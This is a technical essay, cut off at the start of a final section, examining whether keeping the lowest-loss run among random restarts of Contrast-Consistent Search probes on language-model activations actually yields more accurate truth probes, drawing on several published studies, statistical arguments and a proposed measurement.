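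Picking the restart with the lowest loss can help or harm only as much as the restarts differ. Most of the evidence on how much they differ comes from two works that came after the original paper, Schouten and Bloem's paper on contrastive eigenproblems and Roger's post.

### Two kinds of spread

Spread in accuracy is easy to define, as the standard deviation of $a_1, \dots, a_K$ or the gap between the highest and the lowest. Spread in direction concerns the weights. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two runs' weight lists, leaving out the constant $b$:

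$$\cos(\theta_i, \theta_j) = \frac{\theta_i^\top \theta_j}{\lVert\theta_i\rVert\,\lVert\theta_j\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. A cosine of −1 means the same classifier with its two classes swapped. The CCS loss can't rule out this swap, so it makes sense to ignore the minus sign.

Runs can differ in direction without differing in accuracy. For example, in a model with two activations, let $c_i$ be the centred "Yes" activations minus the centred "No" activations for question $i$. Suppose $c_i$ is (1, 1) whenever "Yes" is right and (−1, −1) whenever "No" is right. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) each use a different activation, so the cosine between their weight vectors is 0, but both classify every question correctly.

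Probes with nearly the same direction can also differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose the first entry of $c_i$ is 1 or −1 according to the right answer, and the second is 5 or −5 according to something irrelevant, such as whether the question contains a number. A probe with weights (1, 0) is always right. A probe with weights (0.97, 0.24) has a cosine of 0.97 with the first, but the irrelevant entry is large enough to determine the sign of its score. For example, when "Yes" is right and the irrelevant entry is −5, the score is 0.97 − 1.20 = −0.23, which means "No". If the two entries have opposite signs on half the questions, the second probe's accuracy is 50%.

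A better measure for this purpose weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. With $C$ as the covariance matrix of the differences $c_i$, it is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i^\top C\, \theta_j}{\sqrt{\theta_i^\top C\, \theta_i}\,\sqrt{\theta_j^\top C\, \theta_j}}$$

This is the correlation between the two runs' scores across questions, and it can be computed without labels. It is 1 in the first example, where the cosine was 0, and 0.63 in the second, where the cosine was 0.97. Roger's comparison uses the plain cosine, so his figures can misstate how similarly two runs score the questions.

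Two runs with the same accuracy can still give different answers. If each is 95% accurate, they must agree on at least 90% of the questions, but if each is 71% accurate, the published CCS average, they could agree on as few as 42%.

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* gives an example of probes with similar accuracy but different directions, though it compares losses instead of restarts. Fry and colleagues trained probes with several label-free objectives. Probes trained with one of these, the midpoint-displacement loss, had high cosine similarity to CCS probes. Other reasonable objectives reached comparable accuracy without high similarity. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS succeeds more because of its contrast pairs than because of the exact formula of its loss.

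### Thirty runs on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem give the most detailed figures on accuracy. They train CCS on activations from layer 16 of Meta's open model Llama-2-7b, halfway through the network. They use 30 random seeds on each of nine datasets, once with activations from the answer token and once with those from the period after it.

Some of the datasets contain simple facts, such as which country a city is in (cities) or what a Spanish word means in English (sp_en_trans). In amazon and imdb, the question is whether a review is positive. In snli and rte, it is whether one statement follows from another, and the questions in copa are about causes and effects.

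| Dataset | Answer token: lowest | Median | Highest | Period: lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| sp_en_trans | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| cities | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| amazon | 94 | 94 | 94 | 92 | 93 | 93 |
| imdb | 86 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 88 | 89 |
| ent_bank | 84 | 86 | 87 | 48 | 93 | 94 |
| snli | 49 | 86 | 90 | 81 | 85 | 93 |
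| copa | 51 | 55 | 68 | 47 | 47 | 52 |
| rte | 46 | 50 | 61 | 45 | 57 | 68 |

In 11 of the 18 cases, the best and worst of the 30 runs are within three percentage points of each other in accuracy. For cities and amazon, the choice of run hardly matters. In six cases, the gap is over ten points, reaching 41 for snli at the answer token and 46 for ent_bank at the period.

The low-scoring runs, such as one at 49% on snli, failed to separate true from false rather than separating them with the classes swapped. If the signs were left to chance, about half the runs on comparisons would score 0% at the answer token, but all 30 score 100%. So Schouten and Bloem must fix the sign somehow, probably with training labels. They can't be choosing the better sign on the test questions, as Burns and colleagues do, because then no score could fall below 50%.

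On snli at the answer token and ent_bank at the period, the median is close to the maximum, so most runs are nearly as good as the best one, but a minority are useless. Schouten and Bloem also report a mean of 82 ± 16 for ent_bank at the period, which gives a rough estimate of how large that minority is. If every run scored either 93% or 48%, about a quarter would have to score 48% to produce a mean of 82%. A batch of ten restarts would then include at least one failed run about 94% of the time, and all ten would almost never fail.

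A selection rule can be useful in such a case, and selection is not very hard because the rule only has to avoid the failed runs. Compared with the average run, the rule could raise accuracy by at most 12 points, or lower it by as many as 34 if it kept the worst run.

On Copa at the answer token, by contrast, the typical run is close to guessing, and the best reaches 68%. Some of that gap could be luck, because the best of many guessing runs will usually score above chance. If 30 probes guessed independently on 200 questions, their scores would run from about 43% to 57%. But 68% is well above that range, and Schouten and Bloem take it as a sign that the model represents the answers. A selection rule would help only if it found one of the rare good runs. If only one run in 30 were that good, a batch of ten restarts would include one 29% of the time, and no rule could help in the other batches.

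The spread depends on both the dataset and the token the activations come from. With the same model and layer, moving from the answer token to the period widens the spread on ent_bank from 3 points to 46 and narrows it on snli from 41 to 12. Restarts that agree in one setting may therefore not agree in another.

The table lists accuracies but not losses, so it doesn't show whether the bad runs are degenerate runs, which the lowest-loss rule would discard, or wrong-feature runs, which it might keep. Schouten and Bloem attribute the large spreads to contrast pairs that fail to isolate a single feature, as on copa, where the two answers often differ in sentiment as well as truth. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately produced a split among runs by planting a second feature in the text.

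### A conflict between the two tables

Schouten and Bloem give the means and deviations in one table and the lowest, median and highest scores in another. At the answer token, ent_bank has a mean of 79 ± 10 in the first table, but its lowest score in the second is 84. A mean can't be lower than the lowest value, so the two entries can't describe the same set of runs.

New seeds are unlikely to explain the difference. If the ± is a standard deviation, a mean of 79 with a deviation of 10 implies that at least about a fifth of the runs scored below 84. If a fifth did, the chance that 30 new runs would all score 84 or higher is about one in 800. Something besides the seed probably changed between the two tables, such as the split into training and test questions or a training setting.

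Snli at the answer token has a milder version of the problem. Its mean is 71 ± 14 and its median is 86, but 30 runs with that mean and median would have a standard deviation of at least 15, even allowing for rounding in both figures. The ent_bank figures at the period are compatible with each other.

Results for snli vary a lot at the answer token in both tables, so that finding doesn't depend on which table is right. It is unclear whether ent_bank is stable there, because its best and worst runs differ by three points in one table, while the other implies that at least some runs did much worse.

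### How similar the directions are

Roger compared directions instead of accuracies. He ran CCS ten times on a single dataset with different seeds, and calculated the cosine between the directions for all 45 pairs of runs. He concluded that CCS finds roughly the same direction each time, at least where its accuracy is high, as it was for UnifiedQA and for GPT-J on IMDB film reviews.

The cosines he counts as high start at around 0.4, which may not sound like much agreement. In ordinary three-dimensional space it wouldn't be, since it corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees. But directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If two directions are random, their cosine behaves like a single entry in a random list of $d$ numbers whose squares add up to 1. The squares average $1/d$, so the typical size of the cosine is

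$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The cosine between two unrelated directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.031 for UnifiedQA, which has 1,024 activations per token, and 0.016 for GPT-J, which has 4,096. A cosine of 0.4 is 13 times the typical value for UnifiedQA and 26 times that for GPT-J, so restarts with unrelated directions would almost never reach it.

Still, two weight lists with a cosine of 0.4 are mostly unshared. Some of the difference may be left over from the random start. The published procedure starts with weights of length 1. Where the activations barely vary, the loss depends little on the weights, and weight decay is too weak to remove them. With the paper's learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.01 and one optimizer step per epoch, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by only about 10% over 1,000 epochs.

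Suppose two runs learn the same component, of length 0.82, and each also keeps an independent random remainder of length 1. The cosine between the two runs would be about 0.4, but they would give the same answers if the activations don't vary along the remainders. So restarts with a moderate cosine can still be practically identical, and checking this would require the score correlation $\rho_{ij}$.

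Agreement between restarts isn't evidence that they found truth, because ten runs could all converge on the same wrong feature and have cosines close to 1. Roger's comparison also covers only datasets where a labelled probe does well, and even on such datasets restarts may not be stable. In Schouten and Bloem's ent_bank result, some runs at the period token score 94% and at least one scores 48%.

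### Twenty orthogonal probes

Roger also asked whether the direction CCS finds is the only good one. He used a procedure he calls Recursive CCS, based on an idea from Nora Belrose, a co-author of *CCS-Lib*. The first probe is an ordinary CCS probe. Each later probe has to be orthogonal (at a right angle) to all the earlier ones, so it can't reuse their directions.

He continued to 20 probes, training each on all of a model's datasets combined. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where the first probe averaged 92% and the second 91%. So at least 20 mutually orthogonal directions (cosine 0) can classify the answers about equally well. This result resembles the first of the two invented examples above, on a much larger scale.

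Roger estimates how much information it would take to identify a model's beliefs among such candidates. Choosing one of 20 directions takes $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits. But he found that sums of the candidate directions are often good candidates too. If each direction can be included or left out, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, and choosing one takes 20 bits. He adds that a combined probe may need a different magnitude and constant to reach a low loss, and that he tested the sums with an older version of his code and didn't include the results in the post.

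Ten restarts find roughly the same direction even though there are 20 good ones, probably because restarts are free to combine signals and the recursive probes are not. If many directions each carry a noisy version of the same information, adding them together averages out some of the noise, so every restart tends towards a similar sum. A recursive probe can use only what the earlier probes left.

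Another of Roger's experiments fits this explanation. Using labels, he subtracted the average normalized activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and removed the resulting direction from the data. The accuracy of both CCS and logistic regression then fell to about 50%, which is chance, whereas removing the first CCS direction had lowered accuracy by one point.

The two results are compatible because each of the 20 orthogonal directions can lean a little towards the difference between the averages. If they all lean equally, the cosine can be as high as $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, which is about seven times the typical value for a random direction in UnifiedQA. A commenter on the post suspected that the effect was a fact about linear algebra, and showed the same collapse in made-up data with two separate informative dimensions. The reply agreed that the effect wasn't specific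 to neural networks, but pointed out that on some datasets, removing the difference in averages doesn't have this effect.

This matters for the lowest-loss rule because many different directions can give good accuracy. Restarts that agree on the easy questions they were trained on can still differ on new kinds of question, if those questions vary along directions that didn't matter in training. Comparing the restarts' accuracies on the original dataset wouldn't reveal this.

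### How papers report their restarts

A published CCS accuracy may come from a single run, a selected run or an average over runs. On a dataset like snli, these can differ widely. At the answer token, the average would be about 71% and the median 86%, while the lowest-loss run could score anywhere from 49% to 90%. Even an average over ten runs has a standard error of about 4.4 points when the standard deviation across runs is 14 points.

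Recent papers that use CCS as a baseline tend not to specify which number they report. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, train CCS "as described in" the original paper. That might include its ten restarts, but they don't mention how many they ran or how they chose among them. They use labels to choose the probe's sign by AUROC (the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one).

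Canavan and colleagues compare methods' accuracy on a set of maths problems before and after altering the text. When the alteration is a change of grammatical tense, most methods stay within two points of their original accuracy. For CCS, a difference that small could come from the random start alone, and readers can't tell whether it does without knowing how much accuracy varies across seeds.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives CCS accuracies of 67.0 ± 0.001 on GSM8K (maths problems), 63.0 ± 0.001 on TruthfulQA and 53.0 ± 0.003 on Alpaca, a dataset for judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. Its appendix on CCS doesn't explain the ±. The ± values are probably fractions rather than percentage points, because the TruthfulQA test set has 1,000 questions and a single question is worth 0.1 points. If so, ± 0.001 means 0.1 points, or one TruthfulQA question.

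Even on that reading, the tiny deviation doesn't show that individual restarts agree. Each number behind it could already come from the lowest-loss run out of ten, so the deviation may describe only the selected runs. The paper also reports the best accuracy across layers and both signs, and finds that accuracy varies a lot between layers. Each layer's probe has its own random start, so choosing the most accurate layer also favours layers where the start was lucky.

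A paper can report results over several seeds without measuring how much CCS varies between restarts. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes CCS as a baseline and uses three seeds for its classification experiments. Those seeds control the split into training and test sets, the assignment of questions to cross-validation folds, and random text generation for another baseline. The deviations across them therefore describe how much results depend on the data, not how much they vary across CCS restarts.

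| Work | Restarts | What it reports for CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues (2022) | 10 | The run with the lowest loss |
| *Quirky Language Models* (2023) | 10 | The run with the lowest loss |
| *OpenHalDet* (2026) | 10 | The run with the lowest loss |
| Roger (2023) | 10 | Cosines between all pairs of runs |
| Farquhar and colleagues (2023) | 50 | Every run |
| Schouten and Bloem (2025) | 30 | Mean and deviation, plus lowest, median and highest run |
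| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) | Not stated with the baseline | Best layer and better sign, with an unexplained ± |
| Canavan and colleagues (2026) | Not stated | Scores with the sign chosen by AUROC |
| Cho and colleagues (2026) | Not stated with the baseline | Seeds that vary the data |

Two papers can therefore publish different CCS accuracies for the same model and dataset even if neither contains a mistake. Publishing the accuracy and final loss of every restart would remove the ambiguity. This would take only ten pairs of numbers per dataset, and readers could calculate the selection gain from them.

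## Whether the lowest-loss run is the most accurate one

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of CCS loss and truth accuracy across restarts, whether as a scatter plot, a correlation, or the selected run's accuracy next to the average of all runs. Farquhar and colleagues report the accuracy of 50 restarts, and Schouten and Bloem report the accuracy of 30, but neither paper seems to list the corresponding losses. The case for the lowest-loss rule therefore depends on argument and indirect evidence.

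For the rule to improve accuracy, four things have to be true:

1. Restarts differ in accuracy, and at least one of the ten is good.
2. Restarts with a lower loss tend to be more accurate.
3. This tendency continues at the very bottom of the loss range, where the selected run always comes from.
4. The ordering carries over from the training questions to the questions people want answered.

### How much selection can change

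Suppose loss and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution across restarts. Let $r$ be their correlation, with the sign chosen so that a positive $r$ means lower loss goes with higher accuracy. Let $s$ be the seed spread, measured as a standard deviation, and $\mu$ the average accuracy. The accuracy of run $k$ is then

$$a_k = \mu + r\,s\,z_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $z_k$ is the number of standard deviations by which the run's loss lies below the average loss, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise unrelated to the loss. Keeping the lowest loss means keeping the largest $z_k$. The largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the noise averages zero, so

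$$\text{expected selection gain} \approx 1.54 \times r \times s$$

On a dataset with a spread of 14 points, such as snli at the answer token, a modest correlation of 0.3 would raise accuracy by 6.5 points, and a correlation of −0.3 would lower it by the same amount. With a spread of one point, either correlation would change accuracy by at most half a point.

More restarts make the expected gain or loss larger. The factor 1.54 becomes 2.04 for 30 restarts and 2.51 for 100, so with the same spread and correlation, 100 restarts would gain or lose 10.5 points. The formula overestimates the gain when the correlation is strong, because accuracy has a ceiling. With $r = 1$ it predicts a gain of 21.5 points on snli, but the best run there was only about 19 points above the mean.

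Restarts may also fall into two groups, as in one experiment where Farquhar and colleagues saw a nearly even split. Suppose a share $q$ of restarts finds truth, the others find something else, and every run in one group has a lower loss than every run in the other. If truth has the lower loss, choosing the lowest-loss run out of ten succeeds when at least one run finds truth, which has probability $1-(1-q)^{10}$. If truth has the higher loss, it succeeds only when all ten runs find truth, which has probability $q^{10}$.

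| Share of runs that find truth | Chance of keeping one, if truth has the lower loss | Chance with a random pick | Chance of keeping one, if truth has the higher loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.1% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 75% | over 99.9% | 75% | 5.6% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 90% | 34.9% |

People run ten restarts to guard against an unlucky start. But if a wrong feature has a lower loss than truth, extra restarts make choosing it more likely, because only one of the ten runs has to find it for the lowest-loss run to be wrong. Even if each run had a 90% chance of finding truth, choosing the lowest-loss run would then give a wrong one about two times in three.

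### Whether the ten runs include a good one

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, writes in a blog post on related methods that the effectiveness of CCS is "highly variable across different runs, datasets, and models" and warns that getting a good probe may take many trials. Schouten and Bloem's figures for snli and ent_bank support this.

On easy datasets the runs hardly differ, so it matters little which one is kept. Burns made a related point in his reply to Roger, who had found 20 orthogonal directions with similar accuracy. Burns cared about how many of them were functionally equivalent, meaning they classified statements as true or false in roughly the same way.

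A worse possibility is that the restarts agree and are all wrong. Fry and colleagues provide the best evidence of this. They followed the published procedure of training ten probes and keeping the one with the lowest loss. They used five datasets and activations from three models, one of which supplied both encoder and decoder activations. The table shows five of their 20 combinations. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and AG News is a topic-classification task. "Untrained" is the average accuracy of ten random probes, and the last two columns show how closely the kept direction and the top principal component each line up with 20 CCS probes.

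| Activations and dataset | Untrained | CCS | Top principal component | Probe trained with labels | Cosine of CCS with CCS probes | Cosine of top component with CCS probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder, BoolQ | 60.5% | 52.3% | 78.0% | 88.8% | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| DeBERTa, AG News | 65.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 94.3% | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, BoolQ | 71.0% | 66.0% | 81.0% | 82.8% | 0.78 | 0.04 |
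| UnifiedQA decoder, BoolQ | 63.0% | 97.8% | 87.3% | 98.5% | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| UnifiedQA decoder, Amazon | 63.6% | 94.0% | 76.8% | 94.3% | 0.84 | 0.08 |

With the UnifiedQA encoder on BoolQ, the kept CCS probe did little better than guessing, even though the activations contained the answers and the top principal component, computed without labels, gave a good direction. The CCS probes had an average cosine of 0.81 with one another, but their cosine with that better direction was 0.02, about what two unrelated directions would have. If all ten restarts converged near the same inaccurate direction, no selection rule could have picked an accurate probe, and their agreement would have falsely reassured anyone without labels.

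### Whether lower loss goes with higher accuracy

Burns and colleagues argue that truth has a structure few other features in a language model are likely to share. If so, a probe that tracks a mixture of truth and noise would give inconsistent answers more often than one that tracks truth alone, and its loss would be higher. We would then expect the lowest-loss run to be the most accurate. The argument works well for ruling out degenerate runs, whose loss stays near 0.20 or above.

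A result in their paper also favours choosing by loss, although it concerns layers instead of restarts. On ordinary questions, choosing UnifiedQA's encoder over its decoder by loss raised accuracy by about one point. They then put several wrongly answered questions before each real one to make the model more likely to answer wrongly. The accuracy of the model's own calibrated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, while CCS on the encoder rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Choosing by loss therefore raised accuracy by about ten points on the misleading prompts.

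Fry and colleagues' results with a smaller version of UnifiedQA suggest the opposite. On BoolQ, the encoder probe gave more confident outputs than the decoder probe, but its accuracy was 52%, against 98% for the decoder probe. The paper plots the outputs but doesn't give the losses. If the plot shows averaged predictions, as the similar plot by Burns and colleagues does, the encoder probe would also have the lower loss. An average near 0 or 1 requires a probability near 0 for one text in the pair and near 1 for the other, and such a pair has almost no loss. Someone choosing between these two sets of activations by loss would then have picked the encoder's, even though its probe was far less accurate.

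Training reduces the loss, so if lower loss reliably meant higher accuracy, trained probes should beat untrained ones. But in 8 of the 20 combinations, the kept CCS probe was less accurate than the average untrained probe. Several of these differences are small relative to the standard error, which is about 2.5 points with 400 test questions. However, accuracy was 15 points lower after training with DeBERTa on AG News and 8 points lower with the UnifiedQA encoder on BoolQ, even though training had reduced the loss.

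Fry and colleagues also tried changing the objective. For each pair they took the difference and the sum of the two normalized activations and measured how large each was along a direction $\hat\theta$ of length 1:

$$\sigma_d^2 = \frac1n\sum_i\big(\hat\theta^\top[\tilde\phi(x_i^+)-\tilde\phi(x_i^-)]\big)^2, \qquad \sigma_m^2 = \frac1n\sum_i\big(\hat\theta^\top[\tilde\phi(x_i^+)+\tilde\phi(x_i^-)]\big)^2$$

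A large $\sigma_d^2$ means that the probe separates the two texts of a pair widely. A small $\sigma_m^2$ means that their scores are close to equal and opposite, so the probe is consistent. The midpoint-displacement loss trades one against the other:

$$L_{\text{MD}} = \lambda\,\sigma_m^2 - (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_d^2$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only separation counts, and the method is very similar to taking the top principal component. Fry and colleagues found that the $\lambda$ that best reproduced the directions CCS finds was always 0.9 or higher. By this measure, CCS puts at least nine times as much weight on consistency as on separation.

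They then chose $\lambda$ for accuracy instead. The new probes averaged 75.6% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS, and did better on three of the four sets of activations. The best $\lambda$ was still close to 1 on some datasets, but it was at or near 0 on others. So CCS's balance between consistency and separation isn't the most accurate one for every dataset, and a run can lower its loss by improving the part that matters less for accuracy on a given dataset.

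They call this result tentative, and they used the training labels to choose $\lambda$, so part of the advantage may come from the labels. The top principal component used no labels to find its direction and still averaged 73.1%, two points above CCS, whereas in the original paper it was a point below. Its lead here comes largely from DeBERTa, where it scored 86% to CCS's 77%. On the UnifiedQA decoder it scored 75% to CCS's 83%. This evidence compares different objectives, and loss might track accuracy better among restarts of a single objective. Still, it makes a strong and dependable correlation between CCS loss and accuracy less plausible.

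### Whether the ordering lasts to the bottom

A strong correlation between loss and accuracy could come entirely from a few bad runs. Suppose three of ten runs are degenerate, each with a loss of 0.20 and an accuracy of 50%. The other seven have losses between 0.005 and 0.02 and accuracies of 70, 73, 77, 80, 83, 87 and 90%. If accuracy rises with loss among these seven, the run with the lowest loss is the one that scores 70%.

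Across all ten runs, the correlation is about 0.9, with lower loss going with higher accuracy, because the gap between the degenerate runs and the rest outweighs the other differences among runs. The normal formula would predict a gain of about 21 points, but choosing the lowest-loss run gives 70% accuracy, one point below the average of 71%, and discards the run at 90%.

Defenders of the rule could object that a reversed order of accuracy among the lowest-loss runs is contrived. If the order among the seven good runs were random instead, the rule would select a run with 80% accuracy on average, gaining nine points by avoiding the degenerate runs. But discarding every run with a loss near 0.20 and picking one of the others at random would give the same gain, so the gain wouldn't be a reason to prefer the very lowest loss.

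The very lowest losses may not indicate much about accuracy. Larger weights can reduce a consistent probe's loss without changing any of its answers, and the training loss also falls when a probe fits chance features of its training pairs. Both effects matter most when the losses being compared are already small.

Schouten and Bloem's closed-form methods give some idea of how accurate a probe with the lowest possible loss would be. The methods replace the CCS loss with a related objective that favors directions along which the two texts of a pair cancel out, relative to how much the activations vary there. This objective can be solved exactly, without a random start. One version uses the difference between the variances, and another uses their ratio. The table covers the six cases in which CCS restarts differed by more than ten points.

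| Dataset and token | CCS mean | CCS median | CCS best run | Closed form, difference | Closed form, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snli, answer | 71 | 86 | 90 | 82 | 73 |
| copa, answer | 59 | 55 | 68 | 53 | 52 |
| rte, answer | 54 | 50 | 61 | 50 | 50 |
| ent_bank, period | 82 | 93 | 94 | 89 | 90 |
| snli, period | 85 | 85 | 93 | 87 | 87 |
| rte, period | 54 | 57 | 68 | 58 | 56 |

The exact optimum was never as accurate as the best restart. On average, the difference version was nine points less accurate than the best restart. It was about as accurate as the median restart and about two points more accurate than the mean, ranging from six points worse to eleven points better. The two-point figure is rough because the means come from a separate table that doesn't always match the other columns. If CCS's own lowest-loss run behaves similarly, choosing it protects against outright failures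 on some datasets but does little to find the best run.

On copa, the direction the objective ranked first tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second-ranked direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs, but keeping only the top-ranked direction discarded it.

### Whether the ordering carries over to new questions

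Burns and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Roger found that one probe trained on all of a model's datasets together did about as well as separate probes. So runs chosen for lowest loss can generalize to quite different tasks, which would be surprising if their low loss came only from quirks of the training pairs.

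These experiments don't test whether the discarded runs would have transferred less well, which is the comparison that matters for selection. A run with a slightly higher loss on Amazon reviews might do better on factual questions. Restarts on Amazon also hardly differ in accuracy, at least in Llama-2-7b, so nearly all of them could transfer well.

Burns and colleagues also trained CCS on very small samples and found that it sometimes did well with a single contrast pair, though its accuracy varied widely between datasets. A probe with over a thousand weights can reach a loss close to zero on one pair from nearly any starting direction with only a small adjustment, so the loss is almost no help in ranking probes. When such a probe is accurate on new questions, its accuracy probably comes from the way contrast pairs make truth stand out in the activations, not from its having a lower loss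 than other probes.

Measuring how well loss correlates with accuracy requires labels, but people would use CCS where they have none. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, warn that good results on ordinary benchmarks can make label-free methods look better than they are, and that their failures can go unnoticed in real use. On one of their datasets, where the task is to judge whether a sequence of computer commands is safe or malicious, unsupervised methods did poorly partly because of irrelevant features such as the length of the answer. A correlation measured on film reviews could easily have the opposite sign on that dataset.

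### Selecting by score in other fields

Researchers in other fields also run a method many times and keep the run with the best label-free score, and this works in code-breaking. In a substitution cipher, symbols stand for letters, and a program searches for the key that turns the message into the most probable English. In *Decipherment with a Million Random Restarts*, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein (2013) found that simple models almost completely failed with a few restarts but solved ciphers accurately with a great many. For the hardest ciphers, accuracy was still improving beyond 100,000 restarts.

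Keeping the best-scoring key works because a wrong key for a long message produces gibberish, which scores poorly as English. Very few keys turn such a message into fluent text, so one that does is almost certainly right or nearly right.

Learning disentangled representations is a less encouraging case. The aim is to train a neural network to describe images using separate numbers for properties such as an object's colour, size and position, without being told what those properties are. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) trained more than 12,000 models and concluded that the well-disentangled ones seemingly can't be identified without supervision. Many different descriptions account for the images equally well, so a good score doesn't show whether a model has separated the properties people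 care about. Farquhar and colleagues describe their findings about CCS as analogous.

CCS seems closer to code-breaking when the two texts of a pair differ in truth and little else, as in statements about which country a city is in, but restarts already agree on those datasets. On copa, the answers also differ in sentiment, so there is more than one coherent way to sort them, and the task is more like disentanglement. Restarts disagree in cases like this, which is where people would most want a selection rule.

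### A measurement that would settle the question

Researchers could test the rule directly with little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) provides a template, although its probes train on labelled data. For each type of probe, the paper trained 100 seeds, chose the one with the lowest validation loss, and compared its test loss with that of the median seed and of the best possible seed. Selection reduced test loss by 0.008 on average, and by 0.003 for the median type of probe, while changing the type of probe could reduce it by 0.039. Selection therefore gained rather little in this setting, even though it used labelled loss, which directly measures what the researchers want.

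A version for CCS could go as follows.

1. Train about 100 restarts on each of several datasets, changing only the random start.
2. For every restart, record the final training loss, the loss on held-out questions, the length of the weight list and the truth accuracy on a test set.
3. Fix each probe's sign using labelled training questions, so that a reversed probe can't gain from a second look at the test answers.
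4. Within each dataset, calculate the rank correlation between loss and accuracy, again signed so that a positive value favours the rule.
5. Calculate the selection gain for batches of ten.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 without the runs whose loss is above 0.20.

Researchers have to measure the correlation between loss and accuracy within each dataset, because the rule only chooses among restarts on the same dataset. Easy datasets tend to give low losses and high accuracies, and hard ones the reverse, so pooling datasets could produce a strong correlation even if loss had no relation to accuracy among restarts on any one of them.

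Ten restarts are too few to estimate the correlation between loss and accuracy. The standard error of a correlation near zero is roughly $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, which is 0.38 for ten runs and 0.10 for 100. If ten runs gave a correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval would be about −0.4 to 0.8, so the rule could be harmful or excellent. With 100 runs, the interval would be about 0.1 to 0.5. The standard error would be 0.19 for Schouten and Bloem's 30 runs and 0.15 for Farquhar and colleagues' 50. If either group still has its losses, a useful first answer may be possible without new training.

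The selection gain needs no assumption about normal distributions. Sort the 100 runs by loss and let $a_{(j)}$ be the accuracy of the run with the $j$-th lowest loss. In a random batch of ten, that run wins if it is in the batch and the other nine all come from the $100-j$ runs with higher losses. The average gain over all possible batches is

$$G = \sum_{j=1}^{91} \frac{\binom{100-j}{9}}{\binom{100}{10}}\, a_{(j)} \;-\; \bar a$$

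The run with the lowest loss gets a weight of 10%, and the ten lowest-loss runs together get about two thirds. If the spread across seeds is 14 points, the standard error of $G$ is still about three points, so researchers would need several datasets to detect a small gain.

Both numbers are necessary because the rank correlation can be positive even when the rule keeps a run that is less accurate than average. In the invented example with three degenerate runs, this happens with a correlation of about 0.3. Leaving out the runs with a loss above 0.20 would reveal the problem, since the correlation among the remaining seven is −1.

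The choice of datasets matters as much as the number of runs. Some of the datasets should have texts with a prominent feature unrelated to truth, because a run that finds that feature instead of truth could have the lowest loss. If the selection gain were positive on those datasets too, people would have a good reason to keep using the rule. If it were positive on some and negative on others, they would need a way to tell the two kinds apart without labels.

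## Why a direction unrelated to truth can have the lowest loss

Burns and colleagues expected that few other features would reach as low a loss as truth does. Farquhar and colleagues prove that for every yes-or-no property of the questions there is a probe with zero loss, so the loss alone does not guarantee this. Whether a restart can find such a probe depends on the number of dimensions, the size of the weights and how strongly the activations reflect the property.

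### Any yes-or-no feature allows a loss of zero

Let $h(q_i)$ be 1 if question $q_i$ has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The property can be anything, such as whether the question contains a number or whether a coin landed heads for it. Now define a probe by

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

and put these outputs into the two terms of the loss:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))\big]^2 = 0$$

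$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

The second line is zero because either $h(q_i)$ or $1 - h(q_i)$ is always 0. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac12\big(h(q_i) + 1 - (1 - h(q_i))\big) = h(q_i)$, so the probe answers every question according to the property and has the lowest possible loss, which is Theorem 1. There are $2^{600}$ ways to sort 600 questions into two classes, and by the theorem, each has a probe that reproduces it with the lowest possible loss.

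Theorem 2 extends the result to imperfect probes. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two classes, there is another probe that has exactly the same loss and sorts the questions that way. The new probe keeps the first probe's outputs wherever they already give the wanted answer, and elsewhere it replaces each output p with 1 − p. For example, the pair (0.95, 0.10) becomes (0.05, 0.90), which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No".

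The theorem uses the symmetric loss, which is 0.005 for both of these pairs. Under the original loss, they would score 0.0125 and 0.005 respectively, so changing an answer could lower the loss. The construction doesn't work when the averaged prediction is exactly 0.5, because reversing 0.5 gives 0.5 again, but trained probes should almost never produce that value.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that nobody can defend CCS by appealing to the form of its loss. They caution that the theorems prove only that these probes exist. The probes people train may not be expressive enough to match them, and training may not find them even if they are. Which probe a run learns depends on the prompt, the optimizer and the language model, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of these favours truth.

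### What a linear probe can express

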